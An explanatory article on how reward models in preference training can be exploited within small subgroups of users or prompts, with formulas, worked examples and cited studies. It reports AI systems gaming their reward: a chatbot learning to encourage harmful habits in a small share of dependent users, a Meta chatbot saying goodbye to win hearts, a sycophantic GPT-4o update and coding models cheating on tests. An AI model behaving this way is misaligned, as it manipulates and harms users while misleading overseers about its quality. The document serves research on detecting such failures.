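# Detecting reward-model exploitation confined to subgroups of preference data

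## How does training on human preferences work, and what is a subgroup in it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. People compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers numerically, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. The score only approximates quality, so training can raise it without making the answers better. Researchers usually look for this problem on average, over all users and requests. But it can also occur in a subgroup, a small part of the data such as a few users or one kind of question, while the average looks normal. The model then gets high scores in that subgroup through behaviour that serves those users badly.

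### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which much later work follows. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who wrote sample answers to prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, the labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. The reward model is trained on the pairs of answers within each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairs.

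*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes one such pair from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. A reward model trained on such pairs learns only from which answer the person preferred, not from how much better it was or why.

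To get numbers out of choices, reward models generally rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the score and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

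The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, the amount added could even differ from prompt to prompt. An average score of 2 on medical questions and 1 on recipes therefore does not show that the medical answers are better, though a rise from 1 to 2 on the same medical questions is meaningful.

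The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, the share of fresh comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that the person preferred. Guessing gets 50%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models matched 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, against 72.4% for the labellers who had supplied the training data. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which two labellers agreed with each other. A model may be able to exceed that rate by always picking the majority's favourite. It would match a random labeller about 84% of the time if disagreement were spread evenly over the pairs, but only about 73% if all the disagreement came from pairs that split people down the middle.

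A single accuracy figure also averages over very different tasks. Of the InstructGPT prompts, 45.6% were for free generation and 1.9% were for extracting information from a text, so a reward model could do no better than chance on extraction and lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy. Some newer work reports accuracy by subset, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does for RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

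### From the score to the policy

Reinforcement learning uses the word "policy" for any rule that picks actions, and here the policy is the language model in training. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that training maximises is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. To estimate it, we sample answers from the current policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The weight β controls how strongly training penalizes this movement. Both the reward and the KL divergence are averaged over prompts, so a slight change on every prompt and a drastic change on a few can produce the same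 values.

Labellers cost money and their preferences may differ from users', so some companies also train on the ratings that users leave in the chat window. Each rating applies to one answer rather than a pair, so the reward model estimates the probability that an answer will get a thumbs up or, in Meta's case, a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such a reward model on a million messages to the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested all three with real users.

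With the largest weight, hearts rose by 28%, but the model's helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model, fell by 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% before training to 2.8% after, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. Users tend to leave a heart when they close a conversation, and before training, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one.

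The reward model predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use, and hearts did go up. But a heart did not always mean a good conversation, and no measure of the reward model's accuracy would have revealed that problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly more flattering. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs up and down as a reward signal. A small trial with users had looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and believes that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal.

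### When the score rises and the quality falls

The general name for this is reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The term also covers coding models that cheat on visible tests, which is a different problem. In preference training, the policy exploits a learned score or a user's rating, which is called the proxy reward. The quality that the proxy should measure is the true reward.

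Nobody observes the true reward directly, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. This model, in place of people, labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened, and then fell.

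The gold curves had a simple shape. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty weight above. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues guessed the formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000. More preference data improved the gold score and narrowed the gap. The KL penalty acted only like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

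These results come from experiments that used one model in place of people, and models of the GPT-3 generation. Still, the pattern has held up fairly well in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on the preference pairs, so removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

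Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, raising it further risks overoptimisation. If the same rule held within a subgroup that supplies a hundredth of the comparisons, the safe K there would be lower by log 100, or about 4.6. This extrapolation ignores whatever the reward model carries over from the rest of the data, but it gives some reason to suspect that overoptimisation starts earlier in small subgroups.

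### Drawing a subgroup

A subgroup, or slice, is any part of the data defined by a rule. The rule can be about the person, such as whether they speak a dialect, are a teenager, or have come to depend on the assistant. It can also be about the prompt, such as whether it asks for a how-to guide or raises a political question. Han and colleagues, for example, grouped their live conversations by use and found the largest gains in hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

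The rule may also depend on who labelled the pair or what instructions they had. HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, has one part in which labellers chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the less harmful one. Merging the two parts produces a dataset whose pairs share a format but were labelled by different criteria.

These rules overlap, since people who depend on the assistant probably also ask different questions. For detection, it matters more whether the subgroup can be identified from the policy's input. If it can, the subgroup is observable. Political questions are an observable subgroup because the question is the input. A subgroup is hidden if it affects the labels but leaves no trace in the input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for information that affects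 people's feedback but never reaches the reward model. A labeller's identity is the standard example, and the labelling criterion in the merged HH-RLHF data is another.

Personal traits can be visible to the policy or hidden from it. Dialect often shows in a user's spelling. Income usually stays hidden unless the user mentions being unable to afford something, or the assistant's memory of an earlier conversation adds it to the input. The company may well have a trait that is hidden from the policy, such as age, in a database. It can then evaluate teenagers separately even though the policy's input doesn't identify them.

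### Exploitation, overoptimisation and neglect

For a subgroup g, let Δproxy(g) be the average proxy reward in g after training minus the average before it, and let Δtrue(g) be the same difference for the true reward. Subgroup exploitation means

Δproxy(g) > 0 and Δtrue(g) < 0

This applies to g the definition of reward hacking that *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives for training as a whole. In practice, Δtrue(g) is an estimate, and it is only as accurate as the reference standard, the independent judgement or outcome used to check the proxy.

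The definition uses changes because score levels are not comparable between prompts and because the starting model already has faults that training did not cause. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), an experiment with language models as judges, also measures change from the starting model. It counts a type of wrong but accepted answer as exploitation only once its share of the outputs is at least five percentage points above its share at step 0 in two consecutive evaluations.

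Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of subgroup exploitation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gullible or overdependent and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, it learned to do so with those users while still behaving properly with the others. The subgroup was observable because the users' background descriptions implied these traits.

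When overoptimisation affects all prompts, the same two signs appear throughout. A familiar example is padding, or longer answers without better content, which *ODIN* (2024) describes as the most common reward hack in practice. In Beigi and colleagues' test of length bias, ordinary reinforcement learning increased a Llama model's average answer from 142 to 341 tokens (word fragments). Overlap with reference summaries also rose slightly, so the change counts as a loss only under a measure that penalises padding. A random sample of prompts is enough to expose this habit, but it may barely show one confined to a subgroup.

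Neglect is harder to separate from exploitation. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore mentions it less, and the students who need it lose out. The majority's preferences outweighed theirs, but the chatbot learned no behaviour aimed at them.

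But the two inequalities can hold here too. A shared reward model scores the grant-free answer highly whoever is asking, so the proxy reward rises on the poorer students' prompts while the true reward falls. Ratings from those students alone would probably fall, revealing the neglect. With only a shared reward model, the signs of the two changes are not enough to distinguish neglect from exploitation. One also has to check whether the policy treats the subgroup differently from other students on comparable prompts.

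## How can the average reward rise while one subgroup is harmed?

Any average over prompts is a sum of subgroup averages weighted by size. If the subgroups do not overlap and together cover all the prompts, the overall change in reward during training is

Δ(all) = Σ w(g) × Δ(g)

where w(g) is the share of prompts that belong to subgroup g. A subgroup with 2% of the prompts therefore adds only a fiftieth of its own change to the overall figure. Suppose that the subgroup is a small set of users who depend heavily on a chatbot, and that training has these effects:

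| | Share of prompts | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | 98% | +1.0 | +0.5 | 75% |
| Subgroup | 2% | +3.0 | −4.0 | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | +1.04 | +0.41 | 74.1% |

The proxy and the true reward both rise on average. Even a perfect measure of the true reward would give +0.41 in the bottom row, so a better proxy would not reveal the harm to someone who reads only that row. The subgroup's true reward would have to fall by 24.5 points before the overall change reached zero. The problem is also hard to see in overall accuracy, because the subgroup's 30% accuracy lowers the overall figure by less than one percentage point.

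The subgroup's loss lowers the average, which would have been +0.5 if the subgroup had gained as much as everyone else. But a gap of 0.09 can easily be mistaken for sampling noise. If the change varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points, a random sample of 1,000 prompts, only about 20 of them from the subgroup, estimates the average with a standard error of 0.06.

Each subgroup's weight in the average also has to stay fixed. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny language model to multiply single digits, using an automatic checker that accepted certain wrong answers. They calculate that the share of wrong answers among all accepted answers can rise by 5.7 percentage points even when the share on each problem stays constant. This is because training changes how often the model gets an accepted answer on each problem, and so how much each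 problem counts in the overall share. A chatbot's average could also change this way if an update attracted more dependent users without changing how the chatbot treats anyone.

One alternative is to count the outputs that get worse. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, work with image generators and warn that averages can look good while some images collapse. They propose a joint collapse rate, the share of images that score worse than the original model's on every one of several reward models. An advantage of this measure is that nobody has to define subgroups first. But an image that exploits one of the reward models scores higher on that model, so it isn't counted. The measure therefore works best with reward models that weren't used in training.

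### Why a small share gives no protection

Averaging explains how the harm stays hidden. It doesn't explain why training would produce the harm, and one might expect optimisation to pass over 2% of the prompts because there is so little to gain there. In theory, it doesn't. The training objective from the previous section is a sum over prompts x:

Σ share(x) × [average reward on x − β × KL on x]

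Each bracket depends only on how the policy answers that one prompt. If the policy can answer every prompt independently of the others, the highest total comes from making each bracket as large as possible. Multiplying a bracket by 0.5 or by 0.0001 does not move its maximum. Liu and colleagues give the policy that achieves it:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of reply y to prompt x, r is the proxy reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula contains no term for how common the prompt is.

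Suppose that a user asks whether a manuscript is ready for publishers. The starting model gives a flattering reply 1% of the time and an honest one 99% of the time. The reward model gives the flattering reply 3 points and the honest one 1 point. The formula multiplies the odds of flattery, which start at 1 to 99, by exp(2/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
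| 1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 97% |

Halving the penalty β squares the multiplier, so a modest change in β can turn an occasional bad reply into the usual one. These probabilities are the same whether such prompts make up half the traffic or 2% of it.

A reply's rarity in the starting model gives limited protection. To reach a probability of 50%, a reply that starts at 1% needs a reward lead of 4.6β, and one that starts at one in a million needs 13.8β, so a reply ten thousand times rarer needs only three times the lead. Monitoring the average KL divergence would not reveal much. At β = 0.25, the divergence on the flattery prompts is about 4.3, which is a drastic change, but these prompts are only 2% of traffic and add just 0.09 to the average.

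The formula also shows that exploitation requires the reward model to score the flattering reply higher than the honest one, because replies with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. The subgroup must also be identifiable from the input, because the policy has only one set of probabilities for each input.

### What real training changes

The formula describes where training would end up with a perfectly flexible policy and unlimited time. Real training takes a limited number of small steps and can only reward replies that the policy produces. In a run with 10,000 prompts, 200 of them from the subgroup, and eight sampled answers to each, the subgroup would get 1,600 answers. If the starting probability of a flattering answer were 1%, about 16 of them would be flattering. If it were one in 100,000, there would probably be no flattering answers for training to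 reward.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that rare replies would have little influence even if training could take every possible reply into account. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the push on a reply's score equals the reply's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. An improbable reply therefore gains probability slowly at first, even if its reward is large. In the manuscript example, with no KL penalty, flattery under this rule takes about nine times as long to reach 50% when it starts at 0.1% as when it starts at 1%.

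They also prove, more generally, that if the proxy and the true reward disagree only on replies that are improbable enough at the start, the policies trained on the two rewards stay almost identical up to a chosen time. The threshold for "improbable enough" gets exponentially stricter as that time gets longer, so the result offers reassurance about short training runs but very little about long ones. The proof also covers only a single prompt and a simplified policy. With several prompts and a separate set of parameters for each, a prompt's share of the training data would scale its gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, so a small subgroup would take longer to reach the same end point.

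A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update for one prompt can change the answers to others. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines interference between two prompts by the inner product of their gradients. A small update that improves the answers to one prompt tends to improve the answers to the other if the inner product is positive, and to make them worse if it is negative. The paper uses this to explain why, in training on maths and code, single-attempt accuracy across all prompts can fall under methods that optimise the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. On any single prompt, these methods push the model in the same direction as optimising one attempt, but they give more weight to hard prompts, and updates for those can damage the answers to others.

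A subgroup's share of the prompts does matter in practice, because the other prompts update the same parameters, but it is a poor guide to the subgroup's influence. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) sampled several tasks equally often and found that squared gradients on basic arithmetic were up to 33 times larger than on other maths tasks, which makes the gradients themselves up to 5.7 times longer. A subgroup with 2% of the prompts and gradients that long would supply about 10% of the total gradient length. However, larger gradients did not mean more learning. Neither rewards nor prompt length explained the differences, so nobody could have used those statistics to predict which task would dominate the updates.

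Li and colleagues used 64 multiplication problems, each with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors constant. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half of them finished below the starting level. A control policy with separate parameters for each problem showed almost no difference between the two conditions.

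The result is encouraging because one problem in 64 is 1.6%, close to the hypothetical subgroup's share. An answer that is rewarded on one problem is penalized on the other 63, and because all the problems share parameters, that penalty also makes the answer less likely on the first problem. Similarly, a reward model that penalizes flattery for most users could also reduce it for the few users with whom it earns a high reward.

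But this protection depends on the model giving the wrong answer on the other problems too. A policy that already flatters almost nobody outside the subgroup would incur little of the penalty. Step size also matters, since the narrow error grew in all ten runs at the two highest learning rates. I would not expect the numbers to carry over to chatbots, because the experiment used a model with about 100,000 parameters and an automatic checker. The therapy-style chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did learn to treat a gullible 2% of users differently.

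Sharing can also spread a behaviour beyond the prompts where it is rewarded. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a coding environment that allowed cheating, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One Qwen model's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 3% to 38%. Another's was 3% after fine-tuning on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. A similar spread in a chatbot would harm more people but be easier to detect, because the behaviour would appear in responses to a random sample of prompts.

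### Why reward errors are likelier in rare contexts

All of this assumes that the reward model overrates some bad reply in the subgroup, which is more likely when the subgroup has few comparisons. If the honest reply is truly one point better than the flattering one, the flattering reply still has a 27% chance of winning any single comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula. With five comparisons, a majority will favor the flattering reply about 12% of the time, and with 25, less than 1% of the time.

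Even a large dataset may contain very few relevant comparisons. In a dataset of 33,000 prompts with one pair of answers each, a 2% subgroup supplies 660 pairs. If the starting model flatters 1% of the time, about 13 of those pairs include a flattering reply. If the trained policy then flatters this subgroup almost every time, the reward model may have to judge those replies based on only those 13 pairs.

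Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show how much a single unlucky label can harm a policy. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and several related methods. Their example has three possible replies, and the data cover the best one well but include a bad one only once. If the bad reply happens to win that comparison, the methods can give it far too much probability. The resulting policy has a chance of roughly 10% or more of falling over 0.15 short of the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

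In the opposite error, a good reply that appears rarely may lose comparisons by chance, and training then makes a good starting model worse. Keeping the policy close to the starting model does not reliably prevent either error. These are constructed cases with three options, and a language model that generalises from similar prompts may do better. They still show that good coverage of the best replies is not enough.

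Giving each group its own reward model does not solve the problem of scarce data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) find in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this approach performs poorly when the worst-off group is also a minority. Their alternative learns the traits that groups' preferences have in common, and improves win rates by up to 20%. It presumably helps less with preferences unique to the minority than with those it shares with other groups.

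### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

A reward model can be accurate on the training data as a whole and still produce a bad policy. Liu and colleagues explain that the result depends on the reward model's error on the replies the policy ends up choosing, and optimisation favours replies the reward model overrates. Suppose the flattering reply in the earlier example deserves −1 point instead of 3, and every other score is right. Averaged over the starting model's replies to all prompts, the error is 0.02 × 0.01 × 4, or 0.0008 points. After training with β = 0.25, the same calculation gives 0.077 points, almost a hundred times as much, even though the reward model has not changed.

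This also limits what we can infer from a reward model's accuracy on a subgroup. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 different reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the true reward stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative. They had some success with a measure that ignores mistakes where the wrongly favoured reply still scores below the policy's average, since such a reply is unlikely to become more common. By that reasoning, 30% accuracy in a subgroup could be fairly harmless if the errors were all among low-scoring replies, while 75% accuracy could be dangerous if the errors included a reply like the flattering one.

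Theorists describe the gap between the training data and the trained policy with a coverage coefficient. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a reply's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting model, averaged over the new policy's replies. The coefficient is 1 for an unchanged policy and about 94 for the flattering policy with β = 0.25 on the affected prompts. The KL divergence on those prompts is only 4.3 because it averages the logarithm of the ratio.

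Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the KL penalty too weak. In general, methods that rely on it need data that covers every policy training might choose. A more cautious method, which gives lower scores to replies with little evidence behind them, needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match. Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty that grows with the ratio itself, and prove that it gives this stronger guarantee if the comparisons come from the starting model. Rashidinejad and Tian show that this penalty can fail when the comparisons come from other models, as they often do in practice.

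*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) is more favourable to ordinary RLHF. It proves that reinforcement learning with fresh samples from the policy can perform well even when the data cover only some of the possible replies, and that the guarantee for this method is never worse than DPO's. So one reason to prefer RLHF to DPO is that its KL penalty applies to the replies the policy currently gives.

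However, all these guarantees can miss harm to a small subgroup, just as the averages at the start can. They limit only the average regret over prompts, where regret is the true reward the policy loses compared with a better one. An average regret of 0.1 could mean no regret on 98% of prompts and a regret of 5 on the other 2%.

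## What does a reward model learn when groups disagree?

The reward errors described so far come largely from scarce data, and more comparisons would remove many of them, but not the errors that arise because the people supplying the comparisons want different things. A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, whoever is asking. When groups disagree about a reply, that score can serve one of them badly even with unlimited data, and the data may contain no sign that there were two groups.

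Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse this as a problem of hidden context. They write the value of a reply a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. This can include the labeller's identity, their instructions, the month they answered, and random lapses of judgement. The reward model takes only a as input, and it is trained on choices pooled over all values of z.

### Ranking by Borda count

They prove that, with enough data, the learned scores rank replies by Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives:

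BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof rests on a property of the best Bradley-Terry fit. For each reply, the number of wins that the fitted scores predict has to equal the number in the data:

Σ_b sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

A higher r(a) means more predicted wins, so the reply with more actual wins gets the higher score. The theorem assumes that labellers compare every pair of replies equally often and that the model can give each reply any score. A language model has to generalise between replies, so it will follow the rule only approximately.

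Ranking replies by wins (the Borda ranking) is often harmless. It generally agrees with the ranking by average utility if hidden context only adds random noise with the same distribution for every reply. The two rankings can differ when one group cares much more than another about which reply is chosen.

Take the earlier example of the college-admissions chatbot. Suppose that 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 point of utility from reading about the Pell Grant, while the other 20% need the grant badly and gain 10. (The 80% is from the paper, but the utilities are invented.) The average utility of mentioning the grant, compared with leaving it out, is

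0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

If every student picks the reply they prefer, silence wins 80% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores satisfy

r(silence) − r(grant) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The scores would be the same if the 10 were 1,000, because comparisons don't record the strength of a preference. If the students' choices are noisier and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the well-off ones choose silence only 73% of the time. Silence still scores higher, but its lead shrinks to 0.34.

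Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time and β is 0.5, a reward lead of ln 4 for omitting the grant multiplies the odds of omission by 16, so the trained policy mentions it 6% of the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses the term "preference collapse" for this kind of concentration on a few favoured outputs.

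Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Borda count has the further weakness, long known to voting theorists, that people can gain by misreporting their preferences, so a labeller who wants to influence the model may do better by lying.

A reply's Borda count also depends on which alternatives it happened to face. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups:

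| | Reward for group A | Reward for group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Reply 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Reply 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reply 2 has the highest average. It also has the highest Borda count if reply 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally. But if reply 3's share rises to 4%, reply 1 overtakes reply 2, although nobody's preferences have changed. The researchers looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they had estimated for groups of different political leanings. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions, and the top choice in 136.

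If a company collects new comparisons using replies from a newer chatbot, the ranking of two old replies can flip. To anyone monitoring the reward model over time, the flip would look like a change in what users want, but it could come entirely from the new alternatives.

### Why a good fit proves little

Suppose half the labellers want blunt feedback and half want gentle feedback, equally strongly. Each kind of reply wins 50% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward difference between them is zero. The resulting 50% prediction is right for a labeller chosen at random. But if each labeller picks their favourite kind 88% of the time, the prediction is off by 38 percentage points for every labeller.

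Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a general version in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They describe each person by a list of weights on features of a reply, such as relevance or style. If half the population has one list of weights and the other half has the same list with every sign reversed, each reply wins 50% of its comparisons against any other. A population that doesn't care about any of the features would produce the same data.

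The training loss does not reveal this. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training fits the scores whose predictions are closest to the pooled win rates in KL divergence. If some scores reproduce those rates exactly, the fit is perfect whatever mixture of people produced them. With only one pair of replies per prompt, such scores always exist, because any win rate p corresponds to a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)).

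With three or more replies, the win rates between pairs can reveal a mixture of groups. In the table above, the comparisons with reply 3 imply that reply 1 should beat reply 2 about 55% of the time, but it actually wins just under 50%. To detect a gap that small, an auditor would need roughly a thousand labels for each pair of replies to the same prompt. There would be no gap if the two groups had exactly opposite preferences.

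*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 position paper, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits a single Bradley-Terry model to both. The model's weights come out close to zero. Its mean squared error is 0.008 across the whole population but between 0.06 and 0.07 within the groups. If these are errors in predicted probabilities, the model is typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 within the groups.

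In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error to overall error grew from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups became more different. The ratio in the first simulation was about eight, so the size of the gap depends on the set-up. Real data also provide some support. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that overall measures of alignment can hide differences between subgroups because they give the most weight to the most frequent kinds of comparison. Its training method, which allows the strength of preferences to vary, improved results averaged over subgroups of the PRISM data while staying competitive on the overall measures.

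### Can more answers per person reveal the groups?

The position paper also makes the stronger claim that when groups conflict, pooled pairs cannot reveal both who is in the population and what each group wants, however many pairs there are. For example, a 60% win rate for reply A could come from a population where everyone has the same weak preference for it, or from one where 80% of people choose it 72.5% of the time and the other 20% choose it only 10% of the time.

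The claim is about anonymous answers, and it's much less discouraging once a dataset records which answers came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what each kind of extra information adds. They consider three populations that all produce a 50/50 split:

| | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would decline to choose |
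|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a view but answers noisily | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two halves with fixed, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices give only the first column, which is the same for all three. Asking the same person twice identifies the second population, and allowing people to decline identifies the third. More generally, the lasting part of the disagreement is

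τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves)

where τ is 0 if everyone shares the same tendencies and 1 if the population splits into two equal camps that never waver. In the feedback example, where each labeller picks their favourite 88% of the time, two people disagree in 50% of cases and one person disagrees with themselves in 21%, so τ is about 0.58.

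The formula shows that the usual statistics on labeller agreement omit how often labellers would contradict themselves if they judged the same comparison twice. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other on 27.4% of comparisons. All of that disagreement was noise if they would have contradicted themselves just as often, but if they would never have done so, all of it was a lasting difference of opinion, and the reward model had averaged together groups with different preferences.

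Finding out could take only 4,000 answers, because the formula also holds for averages over many questions. If one person answered each of 1,000 questions twice, and two different people answered each of another 1,000, we could estimate the gap between the two kinds of disagreement to within about four percentage points. But Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that satisfied its assumptions. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make noise look like a lasting opinion.

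Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn from anonymous preference pairs how replies rank by average reward. With two labels from the same person, a method can estimate how much rewards vary between people and partly correct for it. To test a best case, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. Ignoring the groups therefore did fairly little damage in this test, but the test measured only agreement with the average reward, not how well the model served each type.

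Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how often each person would have to answer the same question before the average could be recovered. If a person chooses reply A with probability p, the Bradley-Terry formula makes their utility difference proportional to

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

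With d independent answers from that person, an estimator can get the first d terms right on average. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of answers needed per person rises only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right. Provably, no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. A randomised version needs only a constant number of answers per person on average, but it has to ask some people many more.

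When preferences are strong, this estimator needs many answers from each person. In the grant example with noisy choices, it would rank silence higher until every student had answered the same question 31 times. A student who gains 10 points from the grant picks it practically every time, as does one who gains 7, so only a very long run of answers could distinguish them. LM Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three votes each.

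Chidambaram and colleagues show that one answer per person is enough to detect that groups exist if each person picks a favourite from three replies instead of two, provided that their linear model of rewards holds and the replies are varied enough. For example, a blunt, a balanced and a gentle reply might have feature values 1, 0 and −1, with half the population giving this feature a weight of +2 and the other half −2. Every pair of replies then splits the population 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about the feature. But when people choose from all three, the balanced reply gets only 12% of the choices and the other two get 44% each, whereas an indifferent population would choose each a third of the time.

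Structure in people's tastes can also replace repetition. *Preference Completion* (2015) assumes that everyone's preferences are combinations of r underlying patterns. When there are many more users than items, about r comparisons per user, up to logarithmic factors, are then enough to learn each user's preferences.

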